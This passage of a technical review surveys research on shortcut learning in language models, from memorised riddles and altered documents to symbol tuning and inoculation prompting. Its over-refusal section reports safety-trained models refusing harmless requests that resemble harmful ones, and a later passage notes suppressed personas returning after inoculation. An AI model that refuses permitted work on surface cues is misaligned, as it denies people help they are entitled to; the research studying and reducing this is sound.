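The check measures whether a model remembers a riddle's wording, but a model may know the answer without knowing the exact text. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many of the riddles it could not recite. A more direct check would count how many wrong answers were the original riddle's answer and how many were new tricks. Fascendini and colleagues put both in one category, "inventive". Testers could also rule out recall by writing new questions in the style of riddles.

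All nine models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the prompt asked for a definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore apply to quick answers. Some of the models might have detected the change if they had reasoned through the question first.

### Replacing the facts in a document

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, looked for remembered answers in a different setting and found few. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and replaced names, dates and numbers with invented ones, but kept the sentences and the structure of the questions. A question might ask how many years passed between two events. Each document had 12 questions and ten invented versions. A model that relied on memory would give the real document's answer even when the invented version led to a different one.

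All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. But the wrong answers seldom matched the real document. The rate of such matches, which Tighidet and colleagues call the shortcut rate, was between 1.0% and 3.2%. Unfamiliar names might have kept the models from recalling the real document, so a follow-up with four models kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2% to 3%.

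These rates probably understate the problem. The follow-up averages the rate over questions and counts a question the model never got wrong as zero, and the main experiment appears to do the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 325 errors on 300 reasoning questions with ten versions each, and its rate was 2.0%. If that rate is such an average, between 6 and 60 of the errors (2% to 18%) matched the real document. Even at 18%, direct recall would not explain most of the errors.

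This is good evidence against the idea that models usually skip the reasoning and repeat a stored answer. It is weaker evidence about riddles, because a famous riddle and its solution appear together all over the internet. Tighidet and colleagues used questions written for the benchmark, so a model may remember when two events happened without ever having seen the number of years between them.

More reasoning did not remove the effect of unfamiliar facts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between real and invented documents was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at both medium and high effort. These gaps did not differ statistically significantly from one another.

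### Newer models and consistency

Newer models still make a few mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, more than half of which include an image. The questions form 136 families of four that require the same reasoning but differ in names, clause order or layout. The five best models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

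Kelly and colleagues then measured consistency. They collected six responses to each question and calculated the chance that four responses drawn at random for each of the four questions would all be correct. If $c_j$ of the six responses to question $j$ are correct, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

This measure is severe, since one wrong response among the 24 lowers the score for that family to 5/15, or 33%. The five best models averaged 85.8% over all families, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, but nobody measured how consistent they were across the variants.

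Most of the models' errors (73%) were errors of visual perception, unrelated to the form of the question. In about 8% of wrong responses, the model solved the familiar version of a changed puzzle or accepted a false premise. That is about 0.8% of all responses, but the rate on altered puzzles must be higher, because most questions had no familiar version. The 8% is approximate because a language model assigned the causes after reading one failed response for each pairing of question and model.

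The benchmark overstates how often models fail in ordinary use because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions, so they did not choose the questions to make those 16 fail.

Reasoning made a large difference on some tasks. Between low and high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% overall with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. Models might do much better on the altered riddles with reasoning on, but Kelly and colleagues do not report how effort affects the errors on familiar puzzles.

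Repeated responses also help diagnose a shortcut. A model that follows the form of a question should fail the same altered version nearly every time, while a model that only slips occasionally will get it right in some responses. On average, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six responses, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. A wording that many models fail on is a good place to start looking for a surface feature, and the tester can change one detail at a time until the error disappears.

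## Finding out where the correlation was learned

A model can pick up a shortcut from the demonstrations in its prompt, from post-training or from pretraining. The source matters because anyone who writes prompts can change the demonstrations, but only a developer can change the training data. A tester can narrow it down by measuring the label gap on the same conflict cases in three comparisons:

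1. Compare prompts with and without demonstrations. Use one set of demonstrations in which the feature goes with its usual label, one in which it goes with the opposite label, and one in which it goes with both equally often.
2. Compare the base version of the model with its post-trained version, using identical prompts and allowing only the permitted label words as answers.
3. If the training data are public, count how often the feature occurs with each label at each stage of training. If possible, retrain the model on data without the correlation.

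| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The gap appears without demonstrations | The model learned the shortcut in training | Which stage of training |
| The gap reverses when the demonstrations do | The demonstrations taught the shortcut | Whether training had also taught a weaker one |
| Only the post-trained version has a gap | Post-training changed the behaviour | Whether it created the association or exposed an older one |
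| The feature predicts the label in the training data | The model could have learned the shortcut there | Whether it did |

When a gap appears only with demonstrations, they may have taught the model the shortcut, or they may have helped it recognise a task for which it already had one. Reversing their correlation distinguishes these cases, because only a shortcut learned from the demonstrations should reverse too.

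### Demonstrations as the source

The best-known experiments on demonstrations date from 2023 and used models that have long been superseded. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a shortcut by adding a meaningless trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the demonstrations with one label. They then added the trigger to test items with the other label. With four demonstrations, the accuracy of the open model OPT-13B on film reviews fell from 96.0% to 62.3%.

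The extra sentence might simply have confused the model, so Tang and colleagues also added it to only the demonstrations or only the test items. Let $A_{dt}$ be accuracy, where $d$ is 1 if the demonstrations contain the trigger and $t$ is 1 if the test items do. The effect of the shortcut itself is

$$(A_{11}-A_{10})-(A_{01}-A_{00}).$$

For OPT-13B, $A_{11}$ was 62.3%, $A_{10}$ was 92.5%, and $A_{01}$ was within four points of $A_{00}$. The shortcut therefore caused a drop of between 26 and 34 points. Tang and colleagues also found that one demonstration containing the trigger can be enough to cause a drop. With eight demonstrations, putting the trigger in one caused a larger drop than putting it in four.

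They concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts, but their results support this only weakly. OPT-13B had the largest drop of the four OPT models in six of eight classification comparisons, but the three smaller models showed no steady trend. On product reviews with the sentence trigger, OPT-13B had the smallest drop. When the task was to extract a film director's name and the trigger was a word, the drop shrank from 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model to 6.6 for the largest.

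Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used features that occur naturally. They chose 16 demonstrations that fit two rules equally well. In one experiment, every entailed item had high word overlap and every other item had low overlap, so the labels "1" and "0" could stand for either entailment or overlap. They then tested the model on 1,200 items for which the two rules give different answers, and measured how often its answer $f(x)$ agreed with each rule $h$:

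$$h\text{-accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=h(x)].$$

Here $D$ is the set of test items, and the scores for the two rules add up to 1. GPT-3 davinci, the base model, followed overlap on 69.5% of the items, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did so on 39.2%. Sun and colleagues had found no overlap shortcut in davinci, but all their demonstrations had high overlap, so overlap could not predict the label. Si and colleagues' result suggests that davinci can pick up the shortcut from demonstrations that support it, even when the labels are digits. A model that looks up demonstrations with similar overlap and copies their labels would behave this way.

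The demonstrations in this experiment fit both rules, so neither rule is wrong. Davinci may also have followed overlap because it could not judge entailment. The two models differed in pretraining data as well, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Si and colleagues then replaced half of the demonstrations with items that fit only the dataset's usual rule. Averaged over the inference, toxicity and question-answering tasks, agreement with that rule rose from 39.5% to 52.4% for davinci and from 59.1% to 68.5% for text-davinci-002, but both models still often departed from it.

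An accidental pattern can mislead a model even when every demonstration has the correct label. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a winning entry in a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The prompt describes ten bets and says whether each was the right decision. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. The final question breaks the pattern. In one case, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he wins. The expected value is

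$$0.94\times(-50)+0.06\times 5=-46.70,$$

so the bet was a bad decision, but a model that judges by the outcome would answer that it was a good one.

Small models scored near chance, while many larger ones scored well below it. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the small models could neither calculate the expected value nor detect the pattern in the demonstrations, whereas the larger ones could detect the pattern. Models may also have learned to judge decisions by their outcomes from pretraining text, since people often do this. Asking the final question without demonstrations would test this.

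The trend reversed in the largest PaLM models, and GPT-4 did well on the task. But misleading demonstrations still caused errors in smaller models released in 2024. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven kinds of misleading cue, including demonstrations with wrong answers, demonstrations with a planted pattern, and Hindsight Neglect. All five models made thousands of errors over the whole set. They had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to how a current frontier model would do when it can reason first.

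### Comparing base and post-trained models

Gupta and colleagues also ran the base version of each model on the same prompts. They counted a "flip" when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the answer the cue suggested when the cue was present.

| Model | Flips, base version | Flips, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
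| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

The contrast is large for four of the five models, but the table gives the number of flips rather than the rate. A model can flip only on questions it gets right without the cue, and base models may get fewer right because the prompts were in a chat format. If a base model got only 100 questions right, 11 flips would be a rate of 11%. A fair comparison would use only questions that both versions answer correctly without the cue.

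The researchers also looked for traces of the shortcut in the base models. They tested whether a base model's hidden states could be used to separate the prompts on which the tuned model had changed its answer from those on which it had not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for explicit suggestions (such as "I think the answer is C") was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, the averages were 0.54 and 0.52. So these base models already contained some of the response to explicit suggestions, but this method detected little of the response to the other cues.

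Another problem with the comparison is that a "base" model may already have learned from instruction-tuned ones. The base version of Qwen2.5 flipped more often than the tuned version. Gupta and colleagues note that the model's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and to generate some of it, but they could not test whether this caused the flips.

Even a perfect comparison can't show whether post-training created an association or exposed one that already existed, which is the main weakness in Sun and colleagues' case against post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this by training two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds each. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after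 seeing a high number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that instruction data wasn't the main source of the biases.

This is evidence that post-training can bring out tendencies that a model already has, even if the base version hardly shows them. The finding may not apply equally to shortcuts in classification. Cognitive biases are common in ordinary text, while a link between word overlap and "entailment" is more specific to labelled datasets. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, also trains only a small set of added weights, which may limit how much new behaviour a model can learn. Itzhak and colleagues found a similar pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, so LoRA is probably not the whole explanation.

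### Learning the answer format

Instruction tuning could raise a model's accuracy without teaching it much about the tasks. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by removing information from the training instructions. They fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one version, they cut each task definition to a list of the permitted labels, or removed it if the task was to write text. In another, they replaced the worked example with one that had the right format but a wrong answer.

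Models trained with the shortened definitions did almost as well as those trained with the full ones. The wrong examples made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and only a small difference with 200. The training answers were still correct, so the models could learn from those.

Kung and Peng then compared the models with a program that picked a permitted label at random:

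| Classification on new tasks | Correct answers | Answers in a permitted format |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 12.8% | 27% |
| One training item per task | 43% | 97% |
| Random guess among the permitted labels | 42.6% | 100% |
| 200 training items per task | 52% | – |

With one item per task, the model improved no more than it could have by learning to output a valid label and then guessing. With 200, it scored about nine points better than guessing, so it had learned more than the format. The study covers small models and an early kind of instruction tuning. Alpaca-7B, for instance, did use the full definitions, since it lost 9.6 points on writing tasks when Kung and Peng tested it with the shortened ones. But it lost only 3.4 points on classification, where the list of labels remained.

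That list may be enough for a model to identify a familiar task, which would help explain why "Yes" and "No" can trigger a shortcut when the prompt has no instruction. The experiment doesn't show that the models then used surface features of the input, because Kung and Peng didn't test them on conflict cases.

Their result also points to a flaw in many comparisons of base and tuned models. If a model gives a permitted label for only a share $v$ of the items in each group, its accuracy in each group lies between 0 and $v$, so the label gap can be at most $v$. A model that gives a permitted label 27% of the time can't have a gap above 27 points, however strong its shortcut, and learning the format alone could make the gap much larger. Testers should therefore restrict both versions to the permitted labels. When Kung and Peng did so for another instruction-tuned model, T0, its accuracy rose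 from 34.0% to 51.3%.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning is usually a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Later stages often use preferences instead. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared all three methods on three Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table shows average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%:

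| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: solutions contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Document questions: answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
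| Document questions: answers come late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Document questions: the answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: answers use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in maths and supervised fine-tuning is stronger on document questions. But most of the differences between the methods already existed with 10% spurious data, so they reflect general performance more than robustness. The change in performance from 10% to 90% spurious data is more relevant, and it suggests a different conclusion for document questions. When the planted answer was always "no answer", supervised fine-tuning lost 35.7 points, while DPO lost only 2.5.

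Even that does not prove that DPO resists shortcuts. The supervised training may have changed the models more, because it made three passes through the data, compared with one for the other methods, and used a learning rate four to seven times as high. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned some of these patterns, since a model that puts an unnecessary date in every answer can still be right every time. Counting the dates would have shown whether it had learned that pattern.

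In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects against shortcuts in theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what people in a story believe or intend. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM, a dataset in which they had found shortcuts, and tested the models on new ExploreToM items and on a different dataset, Hi-ToM.

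| Training on ExploreToM | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All three methods produced excellent scores on the training dataset and made the models worse on the other one, so changing the method did not help when a shortcut worked on the training data. The method did matter with better data. On OpenToM, a dataset that passed the paper's checks, the 7B model scored 89.1% after reinforcement learning with reasoning and 83.1% after supervised training.

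Hi-ToM is an odd choice for the second test because Zhong and colleagues had also found a shortcut that gets 95% of its answers right, so a rise in the score would have been hard to interpret. The score fell, which shows that whatever the models learned from ExploreToM did not carry over to Hi-ToM.

A late training stage can also bring out something the model learned much earlier. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with rewards that were random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers. Such rewards can't teach a model the right answers, but accuracy can still rise if the pretraining data contained the test questions, because the training makes the model more likely to recall the answers. Comparing the model before and after this stage would show that the behaviour changed there, but not that the knowledge behind it came from pretraining.

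### Searching the training data

Zhong and colleagues found the shortcuts by asking a language model to propose simple rules and then running each rule on held-out items. They flagged a rule $h$ if its accuracy $A(h)$ beat the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer, $A_0$, by a clear margin:

$$A(h)-A_0\geq 0.2,$$

and if the result was statistically significant. They also measured how much a surface feature $Z$, such as the length of an answer option, reveals about the correctness label $Y$. This is their mutual information divided by the entropy of $Y$, which is 0 if the feature reveals nothing and 1 if it determines the label. They flagged a dataset if the average over all features reached 0.15. Four of eight datasets failed at least one of the two checks.

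These thresholds suit datasets in which one rule solves nearly every item, but they can miss a shortcut that affects fewer items. In the invented inference data from the beginning, 180 of 200 high-overlap items and 320 of 800 low-overlap items are entailed. A rule that answers "entailment" only when overlap is high gets 66% right, 16 points better than guessing, and the normalised mutual information is 0.13. Both values are below the thresholds, even though 90% of high-overlap items are entailed. A tester should therefore also check the label frequencies among only the items that have the feature.

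A simple rule can also be legitimate. If a character in a story leaves before an object is moved, it is correct to answer that they believe the object is where they last saw it. The same rule becomes a shortcut when the question asks what one character thinks another character thinks, because it ignores the second character.

Training models on data with and without the correlation gives stronger evidence of where a model learned it than finding the correlation in the training data does. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on planted sentence templates and showed that such training can teach a shortcut. Their experiment does not show that OLMo 2 had learned the same shortcut from its original data.

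### Over-refusal as a worked case

The same methods apply when the "label" is a refusal. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too (over-refusal). "How to kill a Python process" is a harmless question about computers, but the word "kill" also occurs in requests for help with violence.

Comparing a model before and after safety training shows when the problem appears. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As training progressed, the models refused more harmful requests and also more harmless requests that looked harmful. By the end, the two larger models refused over 90% of the harmful requests, but the models also refused more than 20% of the harmless look-alikes.

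In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted the harmless content from harmful training requests to find out which parts of the training data were responsible. GPT-4o removed the harmful intent and kept everything else, and the researchers checked that it would answer the resulting request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. The researchers called these harmless requests refusal triggers. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels of similarity, from a close paraphrase to a loosely related request.

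The training gave refusals of harmful requests a weight of $\alpha$ and answers to ordinary requests a weight of $1-\alpha$. These are the refusal rates before training and after training with $\alpha=0.2$:

| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
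| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Loosely related | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The Llama 3 model was a version without safety restrictions. Its refusal rate rose by 68 percentage points for the triggers and by 43 for the loosely related requests, so similarity to the harmful training data mattered. But the second increase is also large, which suggests that the model had also become more likely to refuse in general. When it trained only on refusals ($\alpha=1$), it refused all the triggers and 96.4% of the loosely related requests, which is much like a label preference.

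Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary training requests from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless requests based on the triggers, each with a helpful answer. After this training, the Llama 3 model refused 21.1% of requests from a general chat benchmark, compared with 57.2% after training with Alpaca and 5% before any safety training. The model was slightly less safe than with Alpaca, failing to refuse 8.0% of requests on one benchmark of harmful requests, compared with 1.4%.

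This is the strongest evidence that the refusals came from the safety data, because changing the data changed the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about particular phrases, because after training with Alpaca the model also refused 95.8% of school maths problems, which share little with harmful requests. The trigger-based data reduced this to 1.0%, so much of the improvement may have come from reducing a general tendency to refuse. To isolate a phrase's effect, a tester would need pairs of harmless requests that differ only in that phrase, such as "kill a Python process" and "stop a Python process".

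Lu and colleagues' explanation suggests that over-refusal has more than one source. When a model trains on a refusal of request $x$, the probability that it will also refuse another request $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K$:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal}\mid x')\propto K(x',x).$$

$K$ measures how much the model's outputs for the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way. $K$ was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes in samples of 25 requests of each kind, and it stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. This suggests that the similarity was probably already present in the base model, and that safety training taught the model to refuse harmful requests in a way that carried over to the look-alikes. A developer could change the refusal data, or train the model to tell the two kinds of request apart before safety training.

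## Training a model not to use the shortcut

Mixed prompts and calibration leave the model's weights alone, so users have to apply them again for every task. Developers can also train the model to stop using the shortcut. The methods differ in what they change and in what the developer must already know:

| Method | What changes in training | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol tuning | Arbitrary symbols replace the label words | Demonstrations for many tasks |
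| Definition-guided training | The labels are reassigned for every example | A written definition of each label |
| Counterfactual rebalancing | New examples pair the feature with its rarer label | The feature |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt describes the shortcut | The feature and the label it favours |
| Focus instruction tuning | The prompt says which features to use or ignore | The feature's value in every example, and the label that goes with each value |
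| Gradient-based training | Suspicious examples have less effect on the weights | A set of examples without the shortcut |

### Changing the labels

Symbol tuning fine-tunes a model on prompts that have no instruction and whose demonstrations are labelled with arbitrary symbols. The labels no longer reveal the task, so the model has to learn it from the demonstrations. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) applied this to Flan-PaLM, using 22 classification datasets, two to ten demonstrations per class and about 30,000 symbols. They tested the models on 11 other datasets with new symbols. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

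| Model | Instruction and ordinary labels | Instruction and symbols | Symbols alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Symbol tuning also raised accuracy on flipped labels by 26.5 to 34.0 points, although the training data contained none. But the models started far below chance and on average ended close to it, so they still did not reliably follow the flipped labels.

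The training takes a modest amount of computing. A thousand steps took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. The training lowered the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels by 6 to 7 points. Mixing in ordinary instruction data did not prevent that loss, and a higher share of that data made the models worse at following flipped labels. Training on only one or two datasets could also reduce accuracy with ordinary labels.

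Symbol tuning breaks the link between a feature and a label word, but it may leave the link between the feature and the class intact. If most high-overlap demonstrations are entailed, a model can learn the symbol for entailment from overlap alone, and training will reward it for doing so. Wei and colleagues did not test for this, but a developer can by running conflict cases with symbolic labels and demonstrations in which overlap predicts the label.

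Agrawal and Ganapathy replaced the demonstrations with written definitions. Their models take spoken input, such as a request to a bank, and choose from a list of defined labels. In one version of the training, random symbols replace the label names. In the other, the real names are swapped, so "angry" might have the definition of "sad". Both versions change the assignment from one training example to the next, because a model can memorise a fixed one. On new tasks with symbolic labels, the average F1 score was 0.66 when the symbols kept changing, 0.43 when they stayed the same throughout training, and 0.45 with instruction tuning.

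They then swapped the definitions of the real labels on four datasets that they had not used in training. These are the F1 scores for one model, Audio Flamingo 3:

| Training | Original definitions | Swapped definitions | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.772 | 0.165 | 21% |
| Symbol tuning | 0.692 | 0.326 | 47% |
| Definitions with random symbols | 0.766 | 0.522 | 68% |
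| Definitions with swapped labels | 0.780 | 0.784 | 100% |

The 100% figure is an upper bound because the model was trained on swapped labels and then tested on the same conflict between names and definitions, though on new datasets. It shows what is possible when a developer knows exactly which conflict the model will face. It doesn't show that the model had learned to treat any label as arbitrary, since its score fell to 0.534 when the labels were unfamiliar symbols.

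The comparison puts symbol tuning at a disadvantage because that method had trained the model to use demonstrations but never definitions. Also, two of the four test datasets were the French and Korean parts of a collection whose English part was in the training data, so the tasks were not entirely new.

Training with random symbols lowered scores when the original labels were restored. On the training tasks, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.762, compared with 0.836 after instruction tuning. Its score on the new tasks barely fell, but another model, Qwen2-Audio, scored 0.633 on them instead of 0.723. Rewording the definitions lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score with symbols from 0.66 to about 0.6. A developer should therefore test with swapped names, unfamiliar symbols and reworded definitions, because a model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

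### Changing the data

Rebalancing removes the correlation between the feature and the class from the training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, did this for broad topics, such as food in reviews of local businesses. Most Yelp reviews that mention food are positive, so a model may learn to treat any mention of food as praise. For two labels, 1 (positive) and 0 (negative), they measure the effect of a concept $c$ as

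$$\text{Bias@C}=(a_{1,c}-a_{1,\neg c})-(a_{0,c}-a_{0,\neg c}),$$

where $a_{1,c}$ is accuracy on positive texts that contain the concept and $a_{1,\neg c}$ is accuracy on those that do not. Rearranging the terms gives

$$\text{Bias@C}=(a_{1,c}-a_{0,c})-(a_{1,\neg c}-a_{0,\neg c}),$$

which is the label gap with the concept minus the label gap without it. Like the earlier comparison of high-overlap and low-overlap items, this largely cancels out a general label preference.

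To rebalance the data, Zhou and colleagues took texts that had the rarer label and did not mention the concept. They then asked ChatGPT to add the concept without changing the sentiment. For example, it added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a negative review of a zoo. They compared this with deleting examples that had the more common label, and with masking the ten words most closely associated with the concept. The model was DistilBERT, a small classifier, and they tested eight concepts:

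| Training data | Average size of Bias@C |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 points |
| Associated words masked | 4.4 points |
| Common-label examples deleted | 3.43 points |
| Generated examples added | 2.74 points |

Masking did little because a concept can appear in many different words. Adding examples worked best and raised accuracy on texts with the concept from 79.2% to 80.4%. But nearly half of the reduction in bias came from one concept, music in film reviews, where the bias fell from 12.07 to 4.05. For style in shoe reviews, it fell only from 11.56 to 9.16. Zhou and colleagues picked these eight concepts because each had a bias above one point in the original run, so some of those values were probably high by chance and would have fallen in any second run.

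Balancing the labels among items that share a surface feature does not always remove the correlation between the feature and the label. In the invented inference data from the start, 180 of the 200 high-overlap items were entailed, as were 40% of the low-overlap items. Adding 160 non-entailed items with high overlap would make the high-overlap group 50% entailed, still slightly more than the low-overlap group. To match the 40%, the developer would have to add 250 such items instead of 160.

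The method requires generating one text per added example and checking that the label is still correct. It can also introduce a new shortcut. If every generated text has the rarer label, the generator's writing style predicts that label. Testing on conflict cases written by people would reveal this shortcut, and adding generated sentences to examples of each label should help to prevent it.

### Describing the shortcut during training

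Inoculation prompting keeps the skewed data and changes the instruction. The training prompts describe the unwanted behaviour or ask for it, and the developer removes that instruction afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a spurious correlation, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and restaurant reviews rated from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags for the topics it mentioned. The experiment had three parts:

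1. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2.
2. They added a sentence to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
3. They removed the sentence and tested the model on reviews with the opposite correlation, where relying on ambiance would lower accuracy.

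They tried six such sentences and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the skewed reviews. Even the worst did substantially better than training as usual and adding a warning only at test time. A sentence that made the same claim about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the benefit can't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

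Wichers and colleagues explain the effect by how much is left for training to teach. Let $T_0$ be the model's reliance on the shortcut before training, $T_s$ its reliance when the prompt contains the added sentence, and $T^*$ the level that the training data reward. After training, reliance without the sentence is roughly

$$T_{\text{after}}=T_0+k\,(T^*-T_s),$$

where $k$ is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the sentence. Take invented values of $T_0=10$, $T^*=90$ and $k=1$. With no added sentence, $T_s$ is also 10, so training raises reliance to 90. If the ambiance sentence already raises reliance to 80, training adds only 10 and the final level is 20. The shoe-size sentence leaves $T_s$ at 10, so the model ends up at 90, as if the sentence were not there.

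The formula also suggests a way to choose an inoculation sentence with little compute, by testing how strongly each candidate brings out the shortcut before training. In the review experiment, this strength had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training, but the calculation included neutral and irrelevant sentences, so some of the correlation may just reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant ones. In another experiment by the same researchers, on flattery in maths answers, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made an inoculation sentence much less effective.

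Inoculation can block one trait while the model still learns another. In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. But when two traits tend to go together, inoculating against one may block both. In a small experiment by Wichers and colleagues, inoculating against playfulness also kept a model from learning empathy.

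The model may also tie everything it learns to the training prompt, including the skill the developer wants. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that this explains part of the apparent benefit in some experiments. Rephrasing the prompts during training restored the wanted behaviour but brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. The shoe-size control suggests that this does not fully explain the review results, since a model could have tied the shortcut to the shoe-size sentence just as well.

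Adding a sentence to the training prompt takes almost no effort, but the shortcut may come back when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. When Wichers and colleagues put the ambiance sentence back in the prompt, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the sentence. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that similar instructions, opposite instructions and even prompts that shared only a few words with the original could bring back a persona that inoculation had suppressed. This matters in practice because, according to the same paper, Anthropic has begun using inoculation in training Claude.

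A developer should therefore test the model with and without the training sentence, as *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) did, and with paraphrases of that sentence. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their internal representations were closer to the training prompt's, so this similarity can be used to choose which prompts to test.

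### Naming features to use or ignore

Sun and colleagues had little success when they told ChatGPT not to focus on word overlap. In *Focus on This, Not That!*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow this kind of instruction. Their method, focus instruction tuning, gives the same item different target answers depending on the instruction. Suppose travel texts are associated with the label "entailment", but the correct label for one travel item is "neutral". The target is "entailment" if the instruction is to focus on genre, and "neutral" if the instruction is to ignore genre or there is no instruction about it.

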